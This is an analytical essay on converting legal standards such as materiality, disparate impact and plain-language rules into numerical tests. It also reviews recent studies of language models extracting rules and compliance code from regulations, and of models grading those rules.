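Developers often grade a language model by comparing its output with a human-written reference answer. If the reference is one person's encoding, the grade mostly measures how closely the model's encoding matches that person's. In the second week of the copyright experiment, two coders' cleaned rules were 39% similar on average. A model that scored 39% against one coder's rules would look poor, but it would match them about as well as another trained coder did. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without a human score on the same test.

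Disagreement between annotators also limits how well a program can score against both of them. Annotators A and B disagreed about 12 of their 100 clauses. A program that must answer yes or no can match only one annotator on each of those clauses, so its average score against the two cannot exceed 94%. A program that copied A perfectly would score 100% against A and 88% against B. If one model scores 95% against A and another scores 97%, the second may be better at reading law or just better at imitating A.

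Developers can ask annotators to discuss their differences until they agree, but the reference answers then no longer show which ones were in doubt. The Maastricht students' lists looked very unreliable before the second round, at 0.24, and fairly reliable after it, at 0.70. It would be better to keep both the independent and the agreed answers, and to mark the clauses on which people disagreed. A model could then get credit for labelling such a clause as unsettled.

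However, some answers are wrong even when people disagree. Thirteen of the 15 bankruptcy tools were wrong on a point that the courts have settled. A majority vote would not reliably fix this, since most of the mixed teams made "undue hardship" stricter than the courts do. Escher and colleagues found the structural errors by entering invented debtors with different combinations of debts and checking the advice each received. This kind of test is fairer than comparing code because it treats two encodings alike if they always give the same result, even if they are worded differently.

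Comparing a model's answer with a reference answer works best when the law settles the result. For "undue hardship", the reference answer would have to specify which court's test applies, and some debtors would be borderline under either test. For those debtors, a reference answer of "yes" or "no" records the choice of whoever wrote it, and a model that disagrees is not necessarily wrong.

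## What is lost when a standard becomes a number?

Even if every coder chose the same number to stand for a standard, the number would leave out part of what the standard means. Suppose a regulator tests for careful driving by failing any self-driving car that makes more than five harsh stops per 1,000 kilometres. The table shows six kinds of loss.

| Loss | In the braking test |
|---|---|
| Relevant considerations left out | The count does not include how closely the car passes cyclists |
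| Irrelevant considerations let in | A car on streets with many stray dogs scores worse than an equally careful car elsewhere |
| Exceptions dropped | An emergency stop for a child counts against the car |
| Purpose ignored | A manufacturer could lower the count by making the car swerve instead of brake |
| A matter of degree cut at a threshold | A car with 4.9 harsh stops passes and one with 5.1 fails |
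| Chance to contest the meaning lost | The manufacturer can dispute the count, but cannot argue that the driving was careful |

A programmer can repair some of these losses with more data, such as a record of why the car braked. More data won't remove the threshold, because any yes-or-no test needs one. Whether the manufacturer can contest what the standard means depends on the score's legal effect. If a bad score only prompts an inspector to watch the car, the manufacturer can still argue its case.

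### The 5% rule of thumb in accounting

US companies must not publish accounts with "material" errors. Under Supreme Court precedent, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. Many companies and auditors instead assumed that an error below 5% of the relevant figure was immaterial unless something egregious had happened, such as theft by senior managers.

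The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these companies. Its *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) states that relying only on a percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin gives the staff's view and is not a binding rule.

In the bulletin's example, a company has overstated its net income by 4% and its earnings per share by $0.02, which means it reported $0.52 per share instead of $0.50. Its managers and auditor leave the error uncorrected because no figure is wrong by more than 5%. Suppose stock analysts had expected $0.51. The error would then hide a failure to meet their expectations, which the bulletin lists among the circumstances that can make a small error material. The list also includes turning a loss into a profit, hiding a breach of a loan agreement, and raising the managers' own bonuses, and the 4% figure alone doesn't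 show whether the error has had any of these effects.

A percentage can also exaggerate an error. Suppose a company's annual profit falls from its usual $100 million to $1 million in a bad year. A $60,000 error is then 6% of profit instead of 0.06%. An investor who values the company on its usual profit might reasonably ignore the error.

Whether an error is material also depends on the item it affects. A company can calculate almost exactly what it owes its suppliers but can only estimate what a lawsuit will cost, so an error that is material in the first figure may be trivial in the second. An error in a small division matters more if managers have told investors that the company's future depends on that division.

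Even a numerical test requires someone to decide what to count. Three errors that each overstate profit by 3% pass if an auditor checks them one at a time, but together they overstate it by 9%. The SEC staff expect companies to consider errors both separately and together.

The board that writes US accounting standards had already considered numerical guides and rejected them in 1980. It concluded that no general standard could cover everything that goes into "an experienced human judgment". The SEC staff, however, accept 5% as a first step that supports a preliminary assumption, as long as somebody then looks at the circumstances. When an SEC advisory committee discussed the bulletin on its 25th anniversary, experts thought it had fared well, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024). One of those experts, Lynn Turner, was not a neutral judge because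 he was the bulletin's architect.

### Side effects without statistical significance

The Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* concerned a different number, the threshold for statistical significance. Investors had sued Matrixx for failing to disclose reports of a possible link between its leading product, the cold remedy Zicam, and loss of smell. Matrixx replied that the investors had not alleged a statistically significant number of reports. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, and researchers often define "rarely" as at most 5% of the time.

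The trial court accepted this argument and dismissed the case. An appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the appeals court (Appellate Strategist, *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Requirement to Plead Materiality*, 2011). The justices held that the materiality of such reports "cannot be reduced to a bright-line rule". They reasoned that doctors and drug regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might act on it too.

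Statistical significance measures how surprising the data would be if there were no link between a product and a side effect. It doesn't measure how bad the harm is or how much of the company's income is at risk. Two companies might each receive ten reports of a side effect, too few to be significant. One company's reports might concern a mild rash from a product that brings in 1% of its revenue, while the other's concern permanent loss of smell from its best-selling product. Most investors would treat these cases differently, even though neither result is significant.

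The Court instead looked at the source, content and context of the reports, according to vLex's *High Court Again Rejects Bright Line Rule For Pleading Materiality*. The context included a press release in which Matrixx suggested that studies had confirmed that Zicam does not cause loss of smell, although the company had conducted no such studies. Companies still don't have to disclose every report, and statistical significance remains relevant, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*.

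The case also shows how a numerical test can stop people from arguing about what a standard means. The trial court dismissed the claim before hearing any evidence. Under the numerical test, the investors could have argued about whether the number of reports was statistically significant, but not about whether the reports mattered to shareholders. The Supreme Court allowed them to continue their case without deciding whether Matrixx had misled them.

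### The four-fifths rule

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination in employment. Since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, it has also covered "disparate impact", which occurs when a practice that looks neutral, such as a written test, puts one group at a disadvantage. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

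Four federal agencies adopted a numerical screen for disparate impact in 1978, as part of their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), whose text compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as evidence of adverse impact, and a higher ratio as no such evidence. Here are two invented employers, each choosing from two groups of applicants.

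| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,100 of 10,000 (41%) | 0.82 | Passes |
| Small employer | 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 | Fails |

Chance can't plausibly explain the large employer's gap. If both groups had the same underlying selection rate, the standard error of the difference between their observed rates would be about 0.7 percentage points. The actual difference is 9 points, or almost 13 standard errors. The gap also matters in practice, because if group B had been selected at group A's rate, 900 more of its applicants would have succeeded.

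The small employer's result is weak evidence of anything, because a fair lottery would fail the four-fifths test about two times in three. If the employer had picked eight of its 20 applicants at random, four would have come from each group about 35% of the time. The other 65% of draws would have been at least as uneven as five and three, and all of those fail the test. One more selection from group B would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8.

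The guidelines address both problems. Under them, smaller differences may still count as adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and larger ones may not count if they rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant. The guidelines also allow for an employer whose special recruiting programme has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. A programmer who copies only the 0.8 loses these exceptions, which appear in the same paragraph as the number.

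### From a guideline to a software metric

In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticize computer scientists for copying the rule's 0.8 threshold. Algorithmic fairness researchers turned the rule into a formula called the "disparate impact" metric, which was then included in popular software toolkits for checking AI systems. The name suggests that the formula tests whether a system has broken the law.

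A court's inquiry is much longer. The plaintiff has to choose a population for comparison, and that choice can decide the case. For firefighters who serve Brooklyn, the population might be the borough or all of New York City. The court then considers which statistical test suits the facts, and usually gives significance tests more weight than the four-fifths ratio. If the disparity is large enough, the employer can still justify the practice, and the parties may argue about whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The metric covers only part of the first stage, and uses whatever population is in the data set the programmer loaded.

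The formula also changed the rule it was based on. The guidelines compare every group with the group that has the highest selection rate, but the metric compares a minority with the majority. Suppose an employer selects 40% of applicants from the majority, 60% from minority A and 36% from minority B. Under the guidelines, minority B's ratio is 36 / 60 = 0.60 and the majority's is 40 / 60 = 0.67, so both are evidence of adverse impact. Under the metric, minority B's ratio is 36 / 40 = 0.90, which does not indicate adverse impact. A programmer who merges the two minorities into one group may not see minority B's low selection rate.

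Watkins and colleagues also note that the metric's value depends on which outcome the programmer treats as positive. If a bank approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the approval ratio is a comfortable 0.92. But the bank rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so people in the second group are five times as likely to be rejected.

They call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding of disparate impact. That is too strong for the ratio as the guidelines define it, because enforcement agencies have used it as evidence, a use the article deliberately sets aside. Their criticism is much more convincing against software that reports a ratio of 0.82 as "no disparate impact".

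### The rule's status in US policy

The four-fifths rule is losing its official support, largely on legal grounds. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that called the guidelines containing the rule unlawful and unconstitutional. It argues that they make employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. It also argues that disparate impact should be used only to detect practices that were probably intentional discrimination, and that an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose.

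This reading changes what the ratio is evidence of, but not how it is calculated. Under the guidelines, a low ratio requires the employer to justify its test, while under the opinion it is at most a weak clue to a hidden motive, since most hiring criteria affect some group more than another.

Former leaders of the agencies object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

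Agencies have acted on the new policy at different speeds. In July the Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2026) removed references to the guidelines from the federal hiring rules but kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related. Effective 26 October, the Labor Department's office for federal contractors (OFCCP) rescinded regulations that included its own copy of the guidelines (*Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, 2026). The EEOC and the Justice Department sent their rescissions to the White House for review on 16 October, and both were still pending about a week later, according to the government's list, *Executive Order Review Search Results* (2026). The EEOC had planned to publish its final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027.

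Withdrawing the guidelines does not repeal the law behind them. Disparate impact has been in the text of Title VII since 1991, and National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Some states and cities are also adding requirements, such as bias audits for automated hiring tools. An employer may still want to calculate the ratio, but a result above 0.8 offers even less protection than before.

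### Readability scores in insurance

Legislators often require documents for consumers to be in plain language. Some have added a number. A model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the US state insurance regulators, requires life and health insurance policies to score at least 40 on the Flesch reading ease test. The formula uses only two averages:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

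A higher score means easier text. The formula works reasonably well as a rough guide to ordinary prose, because difficult writing tends to have long words and long sentences. But neither average records whether the reader knows the words. Compare these invented sentences:

- "We will not pay if the loss is due to a tort."
- "Your insurance does not cover accidental injuries to other people."

The sentence about torts consists of 12 one-syllable words, so it scores about 110. Most customers would not know that a tort is a civil wrong, such as carelessly injuring somebody. The sentence about accidental injuries has 10 words and 20 syllables, so it scores about 27, far below the pass mark, although nearly everyone could understand it. Reversing the word order of either sentence would make it nonsense without changing its score.

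A policy can also be easy to read sentence by sentence but hard to use. The formula doesn't measure whether an exclusion on page 30 cancels a promise on page 2, or whether a customer can work out what a claim would pay. The model law partly makes up for this with separate requirements on type size and layout. It also lets insurers leave medical terms and words defined in the policy out of the calculation. This is fair to insurers that have to use such words, but it leaves some of the hardest words out of the score.

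The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, requires companies to explain their use of personal data in "clear and plain language" but sets no readability score. A regulator can therefore object to a notice whose sentences are short but vague, such as "We may share data to improve our services." But a company cannot point to a number to prove that its notice is clear enough.

### How firms adapt to a known indicator

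Once firms know the indicator, they can change the score without changing what it is meant to measure. An insurance policy that averages 30 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 33 and fails. But the model law counts a semicolon as the end of a sentence, so the insurer can replace enough commas with semicolons to bring the average down to 20 words. The score then rises to about 43 and the policy passes, although its words are the same.

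Accountants did something similar with the 5% rule. FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure* reports that Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC in the 1990s, accused some companies of deliberately recording errors "within a defined percentage ceiling" and then calling them immaterial. With a fixed 5% limit, a company that earned $100 million could safely report whichever figure between $95 million and $105 million suited its managers. The SEC staff responded by treating the manipulation itself as evidence that the error was material, since managers who deliberately misstate a figure presumably expect investors to care about it.

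An employer can improve its impact ratio by changing who applies. Suppose it hires 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. The next year it discourages 40 women from applying, all of whom it would have rejected. It still hires 30 women, but out of 60, so both rates are 50% and the ratio is 1. The EEOC guidelines allow a finding of adverse impact despite a good ratio if the employer has disproportionately discouraged a group from applying, but software that receives only the list of applicants can't detect this discouragement.

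Employers can also alter the result directly. The Office of Legal Counsel cites New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam and the city threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable. But adapting to an indicator can also serve the law's purpose, as when an employer improves its ratio by dropping a test unrelated to the job.

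The best-known measurement of such adaptation concerns company filings read by investors' software. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang, Yang and Zhang (2023) studied the annual and quarterly reports that US companies file with the SEC. They used the SEC's download logs for 2003 to 2016 to estimate how many of each company's readers were machines, counting any internet address that downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day as a machine. They also measured how easily a program could process each filing, for example by extracting its tables and numbers. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of about 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability.

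That result alone could have an innocent explanation, since companies with many machine readers may differ from others in ways the study did not measure. Making tables easier to extract is also helpful. The evidence on word choice is more troubling. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and investors began using it in programs that score the tone of filings. Companies with more machine readers then cut their use of those words relative to negative words on an older, general-purpose list. Companies that were simply doing better would have had less reason to avoid one list in particular.

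The study covers scores that investors use, and companies could react more or less strongly to a regulator's indicator, depending on the penalty. But a regulator that publishes a list of keywords should expect companies to change their wording sooner than their conduct. Keeping the list secret would slow this down, but would leave honest companies unsure what the regulator expects.

### When a number is the better choice

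Numbers also have advantages over judgement, such as predictability, and people notice them most when a number is taken away. *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) describes employers as unsure what to do as the federal guidelines disappear, although many had found the guidelines burdensome. Experts advised them to keep checking for adverse impact. The law still applies to employers, but they have no official method for showing that they have complied.

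Using a number also means treating like cases alike. When the accounting board considered materiality in 1980, one of the studies available to it had found that auditors' judgements varied, so two companies with identical errors could get different answers because they had hired different auditors. A 5% threshold is crude, but it is the same for both companies, and an auditor can't bend it for a valued client without somebody noticing.

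Judgement is also expensive. Mondaq's *A Broader View of Materiality* predicted that the SEC staff's bulletin would raise the cost of audits. The ratio in the 1978 guidelines cost little to calculate, but employers that failed it faced a very costly inquiry. By the Office of Legal Counsel's count, an employer had to document 19 to 34 "essential" items, depending on the type of study, to justify a selection test. An employer with a ratio of 0.79 therefore had a strong reason to raise it to 0.81 by any available means.

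A rough calculation shows when the savings justify the mistakes. Let *j* be the extra cost of judging a case individually, *e* the additional share of cases that the number gets wrong, and *h* the average harm from a wrong result. The number is the better choice when

*j* > *e* × *h*.

Suppose individual review costs £200 more per case than using a number, and the number gives the wrong result in 2 more cases per 100. If a mistake costs somebody £1,000, the extra expected harm is £20 per case, so using the number is clearly better. If a mistake costs somebody a £50,000 job, the extra expected harm is £1,000 per case, so individual review is worth paying for. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the difference in error rates, *e*, can be close to zero, or even negative if the reviewers are careless or prejudiced.

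The calculation has two weaknesses. An average can hide that the same people bear most of the mistakes, as minority B did when the software compared it with the majority. Also, *e* tends to grow once firms learn the number, so a test that looked accurate on past data may do much worse a year after the regulator announces it. Numbers therefore suit the frequent, similar cases in which Kaplow's analysis favours rules, provided that firms can't easily manipulate the data and mistakes are easy to correct.

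The Flesch score meets most of these conditions when a state official uses it to reject badly written policies before they go on sale. The official may have thousands of forms to check, and an insurer whose policy fails can revise and resubmit it. The score would be a poor way to decide whether a clause was clear enough to justify denying a sick customer's claim. A mistake there could cost the customer far more than a hearing would, and the insurer has already had the chance to choose words that suit the formula.

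## Can language models write the indicators?

Translating law into code by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages a day. A language model can draft rules for a whole regulation in an afternoon. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models usually found the passages that impose duties. They made more mistakes with conditions and exceptions, and they often failed to make vague words more precise.

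### From a clause to a rule

Most of the systems follow similar steps. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, describe one called Policy-to-Tests, which works like this:

1. A program splits the document into passages. Whole paragraphs worked best, because single sentences often lost qualifiers that stood nearby.
2. Simple filters pick out passages that probably impose a duty, using signs such as "must", deadlines and exceptions.
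3. A language model fills in a form for each rule, with fields for the people it binds, the conditions, the exceptions, the requirement and the evidence.
4. A model acting as a judge looks for gaps and contradictions in the form, and a further model call makes small repairs.
5. The system merges duplicate rules. A model then marks whether a test could give each rule a clear pass or fail, and which evidence the test would need, such as logs or settings.

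For the GDPR's right to erasure, the form would name the organisation that controls the data as the one with the duty. The condition would be that a person has asked for erasure on one of the listed grounds, and the requirement would be to erase the data "without undue delay". The evidence could be a log of requests and deletions. The exceptions, such as data needed for a legal claim, are two paragraphs further on, so a model that receives only the first paragraph cannot fill in the exceptions field.

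Datla and colleagues ran the system on parts of the EU's AI Act, the US health privacy rule HIPAA, a US government framework for AI risk, and Microsoft's internal AI standard. It produced 385 distinct rules for about $20. Experienced annotators need five to eight minutes per rule, so they would have taken 32 to 51 hours. That is about a week of one person's work, so the saving is useful, but a few legal mistakes could cost more than that.

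### Finding the open terms and the duties

A programmer who does not notice that a word is open will not ask a lawyer about it. *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to detect such words. Such a detector is hard to test because the Maastricht law students, working on their own, made lists of open words that had little in common.

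People agree much more on which passages contain a rule. Datla and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.83 on that question, so identifying those passages is a fairer test for a model.

*From Regulation to Requirements* (Nair and Anish, 2026), by two researchers at Tata Consultancy Services, reports the largest such test. Their tool, Reg2Req, uses GPT-5 to pick out clauses that affect software and then writes requirements from them. They ran it on all 398 clauses of the GDPR and all 574 of the AI Act. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.82 on the GDPR and 0.78 on the AI Act. On a sample of 195 clauses, it scored 0.82, while a smaller classifier they had trained on the other clauses scored 0.71.

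Nearly all the mistakes were false alarms, 61 in the GDPR and 113 in the AI Act. For example, the GDPR bars member states from restricting the free movement of personal data within the EU on data protection grounds, and Reg2Req turned this into a duty on software not to restrict the movement of data. A reviewer can delete such a rule but won't see a duty that the tool has missed.

Policy-to-Tests missed more, finding 71% to 76% of the relevant passages in three of the documents but only 55% (11 of 20) in the AI Act.

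Reg2Req's good results also depend on its narrow task, which is to identify what a regulation requires of software. A duty to train staff, for instance, applies to the organisation but may require nothing of its software, so the tool could correctly leave it out. A compliance officer who used the output as a full list of the organisation's duties would then miss the training requirement.

### Getting the details right

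Finding a clause is much easier than stating correctly what it requires. Datla and colleagues compared the completed forms with those of their human annotators and found an average similarity of only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. They describe the generated rules as closely matching "strong human baselines", which is fair for finding the passages but not for the content of the forms.

Missed passages don't explain the low similarity. In a separate comparison, GPT-5-mini covered 93% of the passages, but its forms scored only 0.36. It scored 0.54 for the requirement and 0.44 for the conditions. The annotators also agreed less about details than about passages, but the gap was much smaller.

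The judge-and-repair step had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5-mini's overall similarity slightly, to 0.39. It also raised the older GPT-4o-mini's overall score, but lowered its similarity on the requirement itself from 0.40 to 0.27. A repair can evidently make a form tidier while moving the central duty further from what the annotators wrote.

Reg2Req shows the same weakness. Six requirements engineers rated all 1,091 of its requirements from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 4.60 for the GDPR and 4.45 for the AI Act, but correctness averaged only 3.74 and 3.54. The low scores came mainly from clauses with exceptions or conditions, and from clauses that grant people rights. One requirement was for the system to respect "the conditions referred to in paragraphs 2 and 4", but it didn't include those conditions.

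In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), legal experts found subtler faults in rules that a customised version of ChatGPT-5 had written for Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the lawful grounds for using personal data. The rules for consent covered whether people give it freely and can withdraw it, but left out the condition that a written request for consent must be in clear language and distinguishable from other matters. A program built on these rules could accept consent that a company had obtained through a clause buried in its terms of service.

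Horner and colleagues asked models to translate part of Australia's code on telecoms complaints into defeasible deontic logic, which represents obligations, permissions and exceptions. Experts had already written 52 rules for the same text. OpenAI's o3 produced 57 rules, of which 36 fully matched one of the experts', for a precision of 63% and a recall of 69%. GPT-4o, given all the text at once, had higher precision (81%) but lower recall (56%). The developers of an earlier system without a language model had reported 59% precision and 67% recall, but they counted only 36 rules in the reference set, so the results are only roughly comparable.

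The models always labelled obligations, permissions and prohibitions correctly in this comparison. Their main difficulty was naming each fact consistently. The experts used one term for a complaint that the company can resolve within 15 days, while most models invented several, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". A person sees that these mean nearly the same thing, but a program treats them as unrelated. In one case, a rule looked right but could never take effect, because it applied only if the company had complied with another clause and no other rule established that it had.

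### Writing code that runs

A program can fail even if the model has understood the law, so *Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether generated code gives the right results. Experts divided 361 articles from the Beijing Stock Exchange's rules into 1,159 units, each with a subject, a condition, a constraint and any context. They then wrote 307 programming tasks with known correct answers.

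The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote code that passed all the tests on the first attempt when its prompt included one worked example.

| What the model received | All 307 tasks | The 58 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the rule | 53% | 1% |
| The experts' division into units | 61% | 35% |
| The units and the experts' step-by-step reasoning | 78% | 59% |

The overall figures overstate the model's ability to write indicators. In 215 of the 307 tasks, experts had already written most of the program and the model only had to fill in one or two missing lines. It had to write the whole program, as it would in practice, only in the hardest tasks, and it almost never succeeded at those when given only the text.

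The improvement to 59% came from reasoning written by experts. It explained, in about eight steps, how to get from the rule to the code, so the model was mostly turning a plan into Python. When models had to divide the text into units without the experts' help, the best one found the correct boundaries only 49% of the time. Li and colleagues traced about 45% of the failures in their full system to mistakes in this earlier stage.

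Larger models made mistakes too. In a preliminary trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code was supposed to detect when a company had issued bonus shares, but it reacted to any change in the company's capital. Qwen3-235B wrote a check that treated a requirement as satisfied when the disclosure data were missing, so a company could pass by disclosing nothing.

The leading models of late 2026 write far better code than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2025, so these pass rates are probably well below what is possible now. Better programming will help less when the text has several defensible readings. Li and colleagues left extremely ambiguous rules out of their study when they could find no expert legal opinion on them.

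### Generated rules beside the law

Some errors are easy to miss because the generated rule reads so well. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 to turn 30 provisions of Canadian food-safety law into Gherkin, a format that describes software behaviour in "Given, When, Then" steps. The first two rows of the table come from their study, the third from Horner and colleagues, and the last from Nair and Anish.

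| Source clause | Generated rule | Error |
|---|---|---|
| If the label on a foreign-made food names the responsible company in Canada, "Imported by" or "Imported for" must come before the name, in English and French, unless the label shows the food's origin | The label must show the Canadian company's name and place of business, unless it shows the food's origin | Omits the required words and invents a duty to show the name |
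| An inspector must work out the quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20°C | The system must refuse to record a measurement unless the liquid is at 20°C | Turns an assumption into a threshold |
| A company may close a complaint only with the consumer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses | Four rules, each permitting the company to close the complaint in one of these cases | Omits the ban on closing it in any other case |
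| Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it | "The system shall ensure that withdrawing consent is as easy as giving consent." | Copies the open term unchanged |

The 20°C rule would stop an inspector from measuring a bottle of juice in a shop's fridge. The law only requires the inspector to adjust the measured volume by calculation. A reviewer who checked the number in the rule against the number in the law would find no mistake.

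The consent rule is accurate but gives a programmer almost nothing to test. If consenting takes one click and withdrawing takes three, somebody still has to decide whether withdrawing is "as easy".

Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most dangerous kind of error, because software can pass all its tests while breaking a requirement that nobody tested. Their introductory example contains an omission. The Canadian rule on whole egg sets limits for egg solids, water and bacteria, and also requires the egg to meet a standard in another regulation. Claude and Llama both wrote correct tests for the limits, but neither wrote a test for the other standard, which Claude included only in its description and Llama left out entirely.

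### Who chooses the number?

For some rules, the correct output is that no test exists yet. Policy-to-Tests marked 86% of its HIPAA rules as testable but only 33% of its AI Act rules. The AI Act articles it covered require things like "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness, which a program cannot check until someone sets the levels.

A model can make a vague term seem clearer than it is. Nair and Anish showed 25 software practitioners five generated requirements, first alone and then with GPT-5's plain-language explanations. Their confidence in acting on the requirements rose from 2.44 to 3.42 out of 5, and some said the explanations had clarified terms such as "undue delay". The explanations also helped them notice problems, since they raised concerns in 59% of cases, up from 40%. But GPT-5 had explained its own reading of "undue delay", which a regulator or court may not adopt.

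The alternative is for people to choose the number and show how they chose it. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, wrote 43 automatic checks for systems covered by the AI Act. For the "appropriate" level of robustness, meaning how well a system withstands attacks and misuse, they use

threshold = max(*floor*, *claimed level* − *tolerated drop*).

The floor comes from a published benchmark, or from an official technical standard once one is available. The claimed level is what the provider promised in its documentation, where the provider also declares how large a drop it will tolerate. Suppose the floor is 90% of attacks resisted, and a provider claims 95% and tolerates a drop of 3 points. Its threshold is then 92%. If it had claimed only 85%, the threshold would be the 90% floor.

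The system records all three inputs with their sources, so an auditor can challenge them. But the formula does not establish that 92% is "appropriate" in the legal sense. It also gives providers a reason to promise less or tolerate more. Either one lowers their threshold until it reaches the floor, so the choice of floor matters most.

Paul and Nandy tried the checks on a financial advice chatbot and a marketing text generator. The checks found the same 12 problems as manual expert audits. For the chatbot, they cut the work from 72 hours to 18, of which 14 were human review. Two systems are a small sample, and Paul and Nandy point out that the problems count as failures only under their own reading of the Act.

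### What do the scores measure?

Many of the scores measure how closely a model's rule resembles one that people wrote, and those people can be wrong. Under the Australian telecoms code, a company must explain how it prioritises complaints if a consumer is unhappy with the time frame *or* asks for urgent treatment. The experts' encoding covered only the first case. Some models covered both, as the text requires, and lost points because the experts' encoding had no rules matching the extra ones.

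The scoring method also matched generated rules to reference rules one to one. For one provision, the experts wrote three rules and the models typically wrote six more detailed ones. At least three of the six therefore counted as errors, even if all six were right.

Behavioural tests, such as those of Li and colleagues, avoid this problem but still depend on the experts who decided what the correct results were.

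Hassani and colleagues had ten software students rate the 60 Gherkin specifications, two students to each, rather than comparing the specifications with a reference. For relevance, 95% of the ratings were in the top two categories, and for completeness, 94% were. But the second-best completeness category, "mostly complete", allowed minor omissions, and a minor omission can be a breach of the law. Only 75% of the completeness ratings were "fully complete". Of the 105 comments the students wrote, 64 pointed out possible problems.

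The students had no legal training, although the researchers were available to explain the provisions. Most of the provisions also set measurable limits or concrete duties, like the one on whole egg. The results provide little evidence of how the models would handle "reasonable steps".

A safety test can also overstate how well an AI assistant complies with a regulation. Datla and colleagues added three HIPAA rules to an assistant and gave it 60 prompts, many of them written to get around the rules. The share of responses that broke a rule fell from 34% to 5%, but the model that graded the responses compared them with the generated rules. If a rule had left out a HIPAA exception, the assistant could have obeyed it while refusing a doctor's lawful request.

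### Can a model grade the rules?

Having lawyers check thousands of generated rules would use up much of the time saved, so researchers often have another model grade them. To test how well this works, Nair and Anish had GPT-5.4 grade requirements that people had already rated. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of ratings was between 0.77 and 0.85, depending on the quality rated, where 1 means both put the requirements in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. GPT-5.4 gave slightly higher scores, averaging 3.81 for correctness on the GDPR against 3.74 from the human raters.

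This is good enough for comparing two versions of a system. When Nair and Anish removed the step that selects relevant clauses, the average correctness score the judge gave fell by about one point, far more than its bias could explain.

The judge's score is less reliable for deciding whether to accept a single rule. Human ratings for correctness on the GDPR had a standard deviation of 0.87. If the judge's scores have a linear correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, the typical error in predicting a human rating from the judge's score is about 0.87 × √(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.5 points. A person could easily give a 3.5 or a 4.5 to a requirement that the judge rates 4.

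The people in this comparison were requirements engineers without legal training, so the correlation shows that GPT-5.4 agrees with engineers but doesn't show that either is right about the law. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as the model that wrote the requirements, so the two may miss some of the same problems.

In *De Jure*, Guliani, Gill and colleagues (2026) at the investment firm Vanguard had models extract rules from HIPAA, the AI Act and a US law on investment advisers. They relied entirely on another model to judge the results, which it scored on 19 criteria. If the average at any stage was below 90%, the system tried again up to three times and kept the best-scoring version. Final scores were above 4.7 out of 5 for all three laws.

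The system keeps whatever the judge scores highest, so high scores are to be expected. On the adviser law, the judge also gave all four models a perfect 5 for not inventing anything. That is hard to believe, because Hassani and colleagues' students left 16 comments about invented or irrelevant content in a similar task. Guliani and colleagues argue that the judge is not simply lenient, since it failed a poor extraction and gave lower scores for laws with a looser structure. This shows that the judge can separate some better rules from worse ones, but it doesn't show that the rules it passes are right.

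Guliani and colleagues also compared their rules with those from Policy-to-Tests by using each set to answer 100 questions about HIPAA. One model wrote the questions, another answered them, and a third judged which answers were better. The judge preferred the answers based on their rules in 74% of comparisons when the answering model could look up one rule, and in 84% when it could look up ten. The researchers conclude that explicit criteria can replace human annotation, but they would need lawyers to check at least a sample of the rules to know whether the preferred answers were correct.

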